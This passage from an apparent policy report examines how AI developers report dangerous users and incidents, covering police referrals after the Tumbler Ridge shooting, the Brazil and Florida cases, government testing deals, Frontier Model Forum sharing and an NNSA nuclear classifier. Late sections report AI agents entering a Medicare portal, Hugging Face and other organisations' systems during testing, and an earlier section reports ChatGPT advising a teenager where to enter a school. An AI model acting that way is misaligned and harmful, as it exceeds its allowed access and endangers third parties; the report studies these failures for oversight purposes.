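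OpenAI greatly increased its reporting within a year, under laws that had already settled what to report and to whom. This does not prove that the laws caused the increase, since OpenAI also had to detect and process the material. But a company probably could not send 700 reports a day if its lawyers had to find a legal basis and a recipient for each one.

Suspected biological misuse would need a different reporting system from the one used for abuse images. Hash-matching can identify a known abuse image, and such an image is usually illegal wherever it appears, but a specialist has to judge whether a conversation about a virus suggests misuse. A biological clearinghouse would probably receive far fewer reports and need far more expertise to assess each one.

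### How long the legal arrangements take

No developer has published how long it took to put these arrangements in place, so the shorter estimates here are judgements based on the work involved. Within a few weeks, a company with experienced lawyers could probably write rules for reading conversations, prepare an emergency disclosure form and decide who may approve it. Changing its consumer terms could take about as long, plus any notice it owes its users.

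Arrangements that need another organisation's agreement are more likely to take months. Business customers may refuse new retention terms until their contracts come up for renewal. Lawyers from every company must approve an information-sharing agreement, and a European data-protection assessment may require changes to the software. Private Safety Processing also required OpenAI to design a new technical system, and it was still a preview in August 2026.

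Legislation is slower and much less predictable:

| Law | Start | End | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | Commission proposes the AI Act, April 2021 | Duties begin to apply, August 2025 | 52 months |
| California, SB 53 | Governor vetoes an earlier AI safety bill, September 2024 | SB 53 takes effect, January 2026 | 15 months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Legislature passes the bill, June 2025 | Act takes effect, January 2027 | 18 months |
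| CISA 2015 renewal | Original term ends, September 2025 | No long-term renewal by early December 2026 | More than 14 months |

The table shows how long a developer might wait for a legal change that it needs during an emergency. Even a renewal with support from both parties has taken more than a year. The table can't rank the legislatures by speed because the starting points differ.

A developer can prepare for some of this uncertainty by writing a sharing agreement with a second set of rules for periods when CISA 2015 has lapsed. Those rules would limit exchanges to information that its lawyers consider safe to share without the law's protection. Relying on Congress to protect companies retroactively would be risky. One Senate renewal bill would have covered information shared during the 2025 lapse, but it has not passed.

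## How do reports reach the police, and what did the Tumbler Ridge case show?

The police can ask an AI developer for information about a user, usually by sending a legal document that identifies the account or conversation they want. A developer can also report a user on its own initiative, but it first has to judge whether the user is dangerous enough to justify it, and then find the right authority.

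### Requests from the police

Chatbots are a fairly new source of evidence. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* described a US federal request for a user's identity, made during a child abuse investigation, as possibly the first of its kind. OpenAI divides the requests it receives from governments into three types:

| Type of request | Data requested | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
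|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | Names, email addresses, payment details and transaction history | 224 | 620 |
| Content | Prompts, answers and files | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency | Data needed to prevent death or serious injury | 10 | 28 |

The total rose from 309 to 794, or more than four a day. It excludes US national security requests, which the law lets OpenAI publish only as a range. That range was 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025. Agencies can send OpenAI their legal documents through an online portal called Kodex.

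In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65% of the non-content requests and 83% of the content requests, but only one of the ten emergency requests. It did not explain why it disclosed nothing for the other nine. It may have had no data on the people concerned or doubted that there was an emergency.

### From the ban to the attack

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI found the user's second account only after the attack.

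On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the attacker killed their mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. The attacker then killed five students and an education assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School before dying by suicide. Another 27 people were injured, according to Origo's *Kanada pert indított az OpenAI ellen a tragikus iskolai lövöldözés után* (2026).

The next day, OpenAI employees met a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss opening an office in Canada. On 12 February the company asked for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and the province's director of policing put them in touch. These details come from a statement by the premier's office, reported by The Globe and Mail and relayed by The Post Millennial, a partisan outlet. According to the statement, OpenAI did not tell anyone in the government that it might have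 evidence about the shooting. The employees at the meeting may not have known about the account.

The public learned of the ban on 20 February, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the authorities months before the attack. The RCMP confirmed that OpenAI did not contact it until after the attack, according to iNFOnews' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack*. A police spokesman said the Journal's headline that staff had "raised alarms" was somewhat misleading, because staff had raised them only inside the company.

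Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria and would now report an account like the one it banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, but gave no date for either.

The minister then asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year, as *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported on 5 March. By the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed to review past cases, according to *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026). He later apologised to the town in a public letter for failing to report the account.

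### What is known about the decision

OpenAI, the Journal's unnamed sources and the people suing OpenAI agree that the company considered a referral and decided against it. They differ on how the decision came about:

| | OpenAI | The Journal's unnamed sources | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examined the account? | Human reviewers | Roughly a dozen employees | An internal safety team |
| Did they want to tell the police? | Not stated | Some did | The team recommended it |
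| Who decided? | Not named | OpenAI's leaders | Leaders, who vetoed the recommendation |
| Why was there no referral? | No credible and imminent planning | Privacy was a major concern in a wider debate about referrals | To protect the company's reputation |

The Journal first reported the figure of a dozen employees. Edelson, a law firm that represents people suing OpenAI, repeats it in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*.

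Victims and their families had filed seven lawsuits in a California federal court by the end of April. Students and school staff who were present during the attack filed another 30 in September. They alleged that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was responsible for the decision about alerting the authorities. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Kwon also rejected the claim that the people making these decisions did not prioritise safety.

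British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province sued OpenAI later that month. It wants the company to pay for a new school, release the attacker's conversations, end some violent conversations automatically and accept independent checks of its safety practices. According to Origo, OpenAI said it was still cooperating with governments and the police and improving its safeguards, but it did not respond to the province's claims in detail.

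OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' and families' cases, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 18 September 2026). If the cases continue, they may establish who made the decision and why. The September plaintiffs are seeking all of OpenAI's internal documents about the decision, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

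### Which part was missing?

OpenAI's software flagged the account and its staff read the conversations, so a shortage of investigators does not explain why the company made no referral to police in June 2025. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for a referral, which required planning that was both credible and imminent. Someone who writes about gun violence for days without naming a target or a date could fall below that threshold and still be dangerous.

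OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary also wrote that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases. The word "now" suggests that they were not regularly involved in such decisions in June 2025, so OpenAI may have lacked specialist judgement as well as a suitable rule.

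OpenAI seems to have loosened the criteria before the attack, since O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago". Global News asked when the changes took effect and did not get an answer. If OpenAI made them in the autumn of 2025, it had time to apply them to accounts it had already banned, including the one in the Tumbler Ridge case. There is no public evidence that it did so before the minister asked.

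The authority to decide is harder to assess because OpenAI has not named the person who made the decision. If the Journal's sources are right, some people who had read the conversations wanted to tell the police, and their superiors overruled them. Requiring senior approval can prevent rash reports, but it can also leave the decision to someone who knows the case only from a summary. A developer could let trained investigators make referrals that meet written criteria, and require a manager who disagrees to record the reason. Such a rule would have made clear who was responsible, though it might not have led to a referral in this case.

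OpenAI made no referral in June because it had decided against one, not because it lacked a police contact. In February, the lack of a contact did cause a delay, as the company needed a day or more to find the right people at the RCMP. The attacker was already dead, so the delay probably did little harm, but it could have been disastrous if an attack had been planned for the next morning.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have had to assess the messages, decide what the law allowed them to do and keep watching for nearly eight months. OpenAI has given the attacker's conversations to the RCMP, but they are not public, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

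Another of OpenAI's cases, which looks more alarming than the one in Tumbler Ridge on the published details, shows how misleading hindsight can be. According to Mint, which relayed a later Journal report, a teenager in Texas used ChatGPT to role-play shooting teachers and classmates. The teenager uploaded a map of the school, photos of classmates and pictures of themselves holding a gun. ChatGPT continued the role-play for hours and advised where to enter the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the employees who described the case knew of no violence by the teenager since.

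### From a few dozen referrals to hundreds

OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year before the change, according to the Journal's sources. In the summer of 2025, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to discuss around ten cases and agree on criteria. The investigators wanted to notify the police far more often, while the legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing Altman's views. OpenAI did report some school threats at the time, including one from a Tennessee student who appeared to be planning a shooting.

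OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At face value, that is 27 to 53 times the earlier rate.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. The first is an estimate from unnamed people, and the second is OpenAI's own claim, made while it was defending dozens of lawsuits. The company did not say whether it counted users, accounts or separate reports, so it may have counted one person more than once. Some of the 200 could have come from the review of old cases that Altman agreed to in March. ChatGPT may also have gained users, and one quarter may not be typical of a year. The difference is still so large that OpenAI has very probably become much more willing to report users.

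OpenAI did not publish which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests. It said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to news reports about one case in Brazil and one in Florida. It promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but did not commit to including referrals by country.

Two hundred referrals a quarter is more than two a day. If we assume that each takes ten hours to investigate, write up and send, the work would occupy about four full-time employees, not counting time spent on cases that staff examined and decided not to refer. OpenAI now appears to warn the police far more often than the police contact it in an emergency.

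### A warning sent through the FBI

The Brazilian case shows how a warning can cross a border. For about two months, a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo state wrote to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking others and then taking his own life. He asked how ricin affects the body and then how to extract it from castor beans, citing "scientific curiosity".

OpenAI reported him to the FBI. According to a Brazilian police officer quoted by Oliveira (2026), the FBI passed the information to CyberLab, a unit of Brazil's justice ministry, which sent it to the state police. American disclosure law makes it easier to warn a US authority, such as the FBI, than a foreign one.

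The state police received the case on 16 June 2026 and arrested the man on 19 June, a day before they believed he planned to act, according to Correio Braziliense's *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (2026). OpenAI has not published when it flagged the conversations or when it told the FBI. The three days therefore cover only the time after the case reached the state police, and the earlier steps could have taken hours or weeks.

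The police found four bottles of an unidentified substance and a knotted rope at the farmer's home. He confirmed some of his searches but denied that he meant to kill his son. A court released him on 13 August, after 54 days in custody, because the police had taken too long to finish their investigation. It ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother. He had not been charged when Prensa Libre's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* described the case.

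The police had received the farmer's messages and account details but not ChatGPT's answers. Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian criminal lawyer, argued that investigators need the whole conversation, because an isolated message may look criminal when it was a fantasy or an outburst. The answers could also show whether ChatGPT had encouraged the farmer. OpenAI declined to explain why it left the answers out.

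OpenAI appears to have done the same in Florida, where it reported a man who had told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. The sheriff's deputies received only his side of the conversation, according to The Daily Wire, a partisan outlet quoting The Palm Beach Post. But they also had as evidence the threatening and sexually explicit messages he had been sending her. He received eight years' probation, including two years of electronic monitoring, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*.

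The different outcomes suggest that a referral is most useful when the police can quickly find evidence outside the chat. The people receiving these reports also need practice. The head of the Espírito Santo cybercrime unit said this was the state's first alert of its kind and only the third in Brazil.

### The case against reporting more

A mistaken referral can do serious harm. OpenAI argued that police who turn up unannounced could distress a young person and their family. Armed officers may treat a teenager's fantasy as a real plot, and a person in a mental health crisis may react badly to them.

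A man in Strasbourg, France, asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French authorities, and an elite police unit arrested him on 3 April, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalised against his will. He was apparently not about to kill anyone, but he may have needed help, so whether this was a false alarm depends on what the police were supposed to prevent.

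Neither OpenAI nor the police has published how often referrals are wrong. If one in ten were mistaken, a company making 20 referrals a year would send the police to two innocent people. At 200 a quarter, or 800 a year, it would send them to 80. Lowering the threshold for referral would probably also raise the error rate, because it would bring in more doubtful cases.

Reporting may also discourage people from speaking freely. OpenAI acknowledges that people discuss violence with ChatGPT because they are afraid or angry, or are writing fiction. Some may stop if they think a dark joke or an intrusive thought could lead to a police visit, and they would then miss any advice to seek help. This effect is hard to measure because there is no record of what people decide not to type.

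Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, objects to requiring companies to report dangerous chatbot users, arguing that such a duty would almost inevitably require them to analyse private conversations. Geist (2026), in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, noted that Canada's earlier online harms bill deliberately left out private messages and did not generally require companies to search for harmful content. The government had added those protections after critics said a previous proposal would encourage surveillance.

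OpenAI already monitors ChatGPT voluntarily, but a reporting duty could make it difficult for the company to stop. It could also force monitoring on companies that had chosen to protect their users' privacy.

These objections are a good reason to have trained people read a conversation before anyone calls the police, and to publish how many reports turn out to be mistaken. They are weaker when several reviewers have read the conversations and believe the danger is real, as the Journal's sources said happened in the Tumbler Ridge case.

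Short of calling the police, a developer can also alert someone close to the user. OpenAI can already notify parents in rare cases when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. In April it planned to let adults choose a trusted contact, whom it would notify if they might need support. But a relative may be the intended victim, as in Brazil, and few people planning an attack would choose a contact who might stop them.

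### Canada's proposed law

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026, four months after the attack. It would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. The maximum administrative penalty would be the greater of 10 million Canadian dollars and 3% of worldwide revenue, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-34 At A Glance*. Like the earlier bill, it would not require companies to search proactively for harmful content, and it leaves important details to later regulations.

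The law firm Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* concluded that ChatGPT and Claude meet four of the five parts of the bill's definition of a chatbot service. The least certain part is whether a service can simulate a lasting human-like relationship. British Columbia's attorney general said the law could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

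C-34 was still a bill on 20 October 2026, when Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) was last updated. The government expects to need 18 months to set up the new regulator if Parliament approves the bill, according to Global News' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*. Even if the bill had passed that day, the regulator would not have been ready until about April 2028, more than two years after the attack.

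## How are channels to governments and other developers set up?

Some serious cases require contacts beyond the police. If an investigator suspects a weapons project, the developer may need a government scientist to assess it. If the investigator finds a hacking campaign, the developer may need to warn a security agency, the victims and rival developers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, pointed out that Anthropic's own monitoring had uncovered the espionage campaign the company disclosed in November 2025, and took this as a reason for companies and governments to share information.

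The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident response from information sharing and incident reporting, which people often confuse with it. In information sharing, companies and governments continually exchange information to prepare for future threats. In incident reporting, a developer notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because a law or agreement requires it. The Forum warns that an authority may have a system for receiving reports and still lack the staff to act on them.

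### What a working channel needs

To set up a channel, each side first names an office and staffs it at all hours. An individual's phone number is useful only until that person changes jobs. The Forum notes that a warning may not reach those who most need it if nobody is responsible for receiving it.

The person who answers also needs permission to share information. If an investigator must get approval from lawyers, communications staff and an executive before every message, having a contact saves little time. The developer can decide beforehand what its contact may disclose without further approval, and the authority can decide which other agencies its contact may alert.

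Ordinary email is good enough to ask for an urgent call, but sending a user's conversations or details of a toxin or unpatched software flaw requires an encrypted system that both sides have already tested.

These channels also need rules on what the recipient may do with the information. A developer will share less if a rival could use it to improve a product or a regulator could use it to impose a fine. The Forum therefore recommends that joining a voluntary exchange not trigger a legal duty to report.

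Classified government information is harder to share. In the United States, people generally need a security clearance to see it, and they can't apply for one without a sponsor, such as a government agency or an approved contractor. The background investigation usually takes months, and a developer can't shorten it by paying more. The developer can hire somebody who already has a clearance, but that person isn't allowed to share classified information with uncleared colleagues who write the filters.

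Finally, both sides need practice. The Forum argues that organisations respond better if they write plans, test how staff escalate a case and get to know outside partners in advance. It offers no data for this, but an exercise would at least reveal an outdated phone number before an emergency.

Few developers have published whom they would call in an emergency. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, collected what eight of them had disclosed. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, made the most specific claim. It said it had 24-hour contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological and cyber threats, and had held at least one live emergency drill in the past year. OpenAI described formal response plans and staff on call, but the institute's summary of its answer mentions no government contacts. Both accounts are self-reported,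 so the difference may partly reflect what each company chose to disclose.

Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard, and Google DeepMind aimed to share information about models that posed a serious unmitigated risk. Those commitments concern what a model can do, and neither specifies whom an investigator should contact about a dangerous user.

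### Testing agreements with the US and British governments

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, test their models for national security risks before release. The office later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

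Three more companies signed agreements with CAISI 21 months after the first two companies signed theirs. According to NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including tests of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none so that its staff can see what the models can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

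CAISI is the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government, but only for testing, research and good practice, and it does not investigate people. An Anthropic employee who suspected a scientist of weapons work would still have to reach an agency that does. The testing may make that easier. Specialists from several agencies take part and give feedback through a joint group called the TRAINS Taskforce, so a developer's staff may already have met the person they need to contact.

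The channel to the British government also developed gradually. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how initial consultations with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute grew into ongoing access to the company's systems within about a year. Anthropic valued the two governments' knowledge of cybersecurity and intelligence analysis, which a private company would struggle to reproduce.

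Such contacts can also weaken. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* described an American office that had lost staff, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The government had dismissed one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The office had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

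Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the office's staff to report informally to the White House. Critics feared political interference in its findings, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. A developer that made its contacts in 2024 can't assume the same people will still respond or have the same authority.

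### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

AI companies founded the Forum in July 2023 and tasked it with setting up secure ways to share safety information. On 28 March 2025, 20 months later, the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share this information.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers from the member companies spent about a year defining the agreement's scope and legal protections. The companies shared some information before signing. When Anthropic published several ways of defeating models' safeguards, and when OpenAI published its threat reports, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Public findings were easier to pass on because the companies had already decided to release them.

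The agreement lets members share information about weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving detection, testing models or preparing for incidents. The Forum also built legal and technical safeguards to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

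These categories fit some misuse better than others. Members could share a new method of getting weapons advice past a filter, along with indicators about the people using it. A network that used ChatGPT to translate scam messages would fit less clearly, because it neither broke into the model nor revealed a capability for mass harm. Companies can still warn each other directly. A tip from OpenAI about a banned user led Anthropic to an influence operation in Kenya, although neither company said whether the tip went through the Forum.

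At the end of 2025, the Future of Life Institute still described the agreement's implementation and use as unclear. A few months later, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use questions about biology and hacking. The Forum credited the exchange with real improvements in security but did not publish examples, the number of warnings or how long they took to deliver.

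The Forum spent the year after the agreement was signed designing and introducing procedures for using it. Sharing remained limited to Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so a banned user could move to xAI or a Chinese developer without the new company receiving a warning through this route. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading developers and was exploring exchanges with governments.

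### A nuclear filter built with the US government

Anthropic could not test on its own whether Claude gave away nuclear weapons secrets, because its staff could not know all of them. In April 2024 it began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous information from Claude 3 Sonnet and later from a newer model.

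Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed its test with the federal government was the first use of a leading AI model in a top-secret environment. The company prepared Claude for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business. A developer without such a partner would probably have needed longer.

After a year of tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier to separate dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how they worked together despite the secrecy on both sides. The NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, so the agency never had to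 read users' conversations. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning, so the rates don't apply to everyday traffic, as with OpenAI's biology test. When Anthropic used the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second program, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

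Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The project took 16 months, but building the classifier apparently took only about the last four. Anthropic found that bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company was harder than the technical work. It planned to share its approach through the Forum, which might save other developers some of that time, although each would still need its own arrangement with the NNSA.

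### Two American plans for sharing cyber threats

In July 2025 the White House proposed an information-sharing centre for AI security. Industries such as banking and healthcare already have similar centres, where companies exchange warnings with one another and the government. The AI centre would give developers one recognised place to send threat intelligence and report software flaws and incidents.

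By February 2026 the government had not decided what form its planned AI information-sharing centre should take. Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), called the plan a "pre-decisional memo", and Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reported that he knew of no launch date. Officials were still considering how to divide leadership between government and industry, and wanted to avoid duplicating existing groups. No later announcement of a launch is on record, so developers can't yet plan around the centre.

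The government was also replacing its general framework for private talks with companies that run critical infrastructure. FDD (2026), another Washington think tank, urged the government to finish the replacement, called ANCHOR, and explain how its legal protections compared with those of the old framework. Companies have good reason to say little if they don't know whether officials can keep a discussion confidential.

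The government built a narrower channel much faster. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI systems discover. The White House announced it six weeks later as Gold Eagle (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). In August, CISA and the Treasury launched a tool for sorting the flaw reports.

Gold Eagle builds on VINCE, a platform CISA already used to coordinate the repair of software flaws. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that the new tool checks reports and removes duplicates, and the valid ones then go into VINCE. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider how the programme will handle liability and confidentiality before they join. Gold Eagle was designed for software flaws, so a developer could not use it to report a virologist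 whose behaviour seemed suspicious.

| Arrangement | Start | Latest dated step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Forum founded, July 2023 | Signed agreement announced, 28 March 2025 | 20 months |
| Nuclear classifier | NNSA begins testing Claude, April 2024 | Classifier announced, 21 August 2025 | 16 months |
| US testing agreements | Anthropic and OpenAI sign, August 2024 | Three more companies sign, 5 May 2026 | 21 months |
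| US information-sharing centre for AI | White House proposal, July 2025 | Still undecided, 3 February 2026 | More than 6 months |
| Gold Eagle | Executive order, 2 June 2026 | Clearinghouse announced, 14 July 2026 | 6 weeks |

None of these periods is a minimum. The figure for the testing agreements measures how long the programme took to reach more companies, not how long one agreement took to negotiate. Gold Eagle's six weeks suggest that a government can move quickly when it has an existing system to extend and a presidential deadline to meet. In the slower projects, it took many months, even with willing partners, to settle what competitors or a secretive agency could safely share.

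### When OpenAI's agent entered an Australian government system

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) entered other organisations' systems while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training them. No customer had misused the models, but the developers still needed to be able to notice what had happened, investigate it and tell the right people, as they would in a misuse case.

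One OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened early on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in California. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Documents that the government released in November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, make it possible to time most of what followed:

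| Stage | Dates in eastern Australia | Time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the incident internally | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Agency staff notice the email | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
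| The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

The first delay was in detection. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the incident only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Better government contacts would not have helped in those weeks, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

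The next 29 days of delay were in reporting. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But after reading the email, Services Australia needed only four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw with its own security testers. OpenAI could have sent a short provisional warning in August while it continued investigating. This is compatible with the Forum's advice that reporting deadlines should leave time for thorough analysis, as long as the first notice doesn't have to explain the cause.

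OpenAI sent the email to a public inbox that Services Australia had set up for reports of security flaws. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "unacceptable", though an independent researcher would have used the same inbox. The agency checked it only once a day, although its security centre worked around the clock. In February, after the Tumbler Ridge attack, OpenAI had promised Canada direct police contacts. Seven months later, it apparently had no equivalent in Australia, or did not use one.

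A named contact could have saved at most nine of the 92 days between the agent's access and the message to the prime minister's office. The delay inside OpenAI was far longer. But nine days could matter a great deal in a more dangerous case.

Contacts within the government were also weak. Australia had launched an AI Safety Institute early in 2026, but Services Australia had not consulted it by 19 September, when a minister's aide asked whether the agency had done so. The aide suggested consulting it soon "as we will get asked when they were advised". The agency's security chief replied that his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem.

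The two sides also hadn't agreed who could announce the breach. On 18 September the minister's staff worried that OpenAI would make it public before they were ready, and the security chief planned to ask the company to wait for a joint decision. Australia's signals intelligence agency had contacted OpenAI on 16 September, but the call it helped arrange with the company's security team in San Francisco was not due until 22 September. An agreement made in advance could have covered both the announcement and an emergency call.

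The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had not met those requirements, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

### Hugging Face and Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after the disclosure and a week after the attack ended.

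That is much faster than in the Medicare case, but the developer's own monitoring again failed to reveal the attack in time. The case also shows that channels have to let outside organisations contact developers. An organisation under attack may not know whose model is involved, so it needs a way to ask several developers at once to search their records, which a list of government contacts would not provide.

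On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April, at least three months earlier. These dates alone don't show how long Anthropic took to notice or to tell the organisations.

Developers often disclosed such incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Delays in noticing an incident and delays in reporting it need different remedies. To notice an agent's actions sooner, a developer has to monitor its own tests and employ people who read the alerts. To report them sooner, it needs a rule for when to send a first warning, someone with the authority to send it, and the right address.

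A group of 26 members of the US House of Representatives wants to bring developers, independent experts and officials together quickly after an incident, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). On 12 November, the White House's AI task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. It also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and other essential services to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences.

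CISA, which already works with many of those companies, is not part of the task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that its absence could make cooperation with the companies harder.

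## Why can this capacity not be hired when a dangerous capability appears?

A full response team is expensive, so a developer might prefer to wait until one of its models is clearly dangerous and then spend whatever it takes. The argument against waiting has four premises:

1. Some steps can't start until others have finished.
2. Trust and records of past misuse build up only with time.
3. New staff use up the time of experienced staff before they are much help.
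4. Once a danger is obvious, developers and governments all look for the same few people.

If these premises hold, building this capacity takes a minimum amount of time that money can't reduce. A developer that waits will be late whenever the warning time is shorter than that minimum. The premises don't establish how long the minimum is, and they are more convincing for some parts of the capacity than for others.

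### Does adding people slow a team down?

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. When the project fell behind, he added programmers, and he later concluded that this had delayed it further. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, he wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". He called this rule, now known as Brooks's law, an "outrageous oversimplification".

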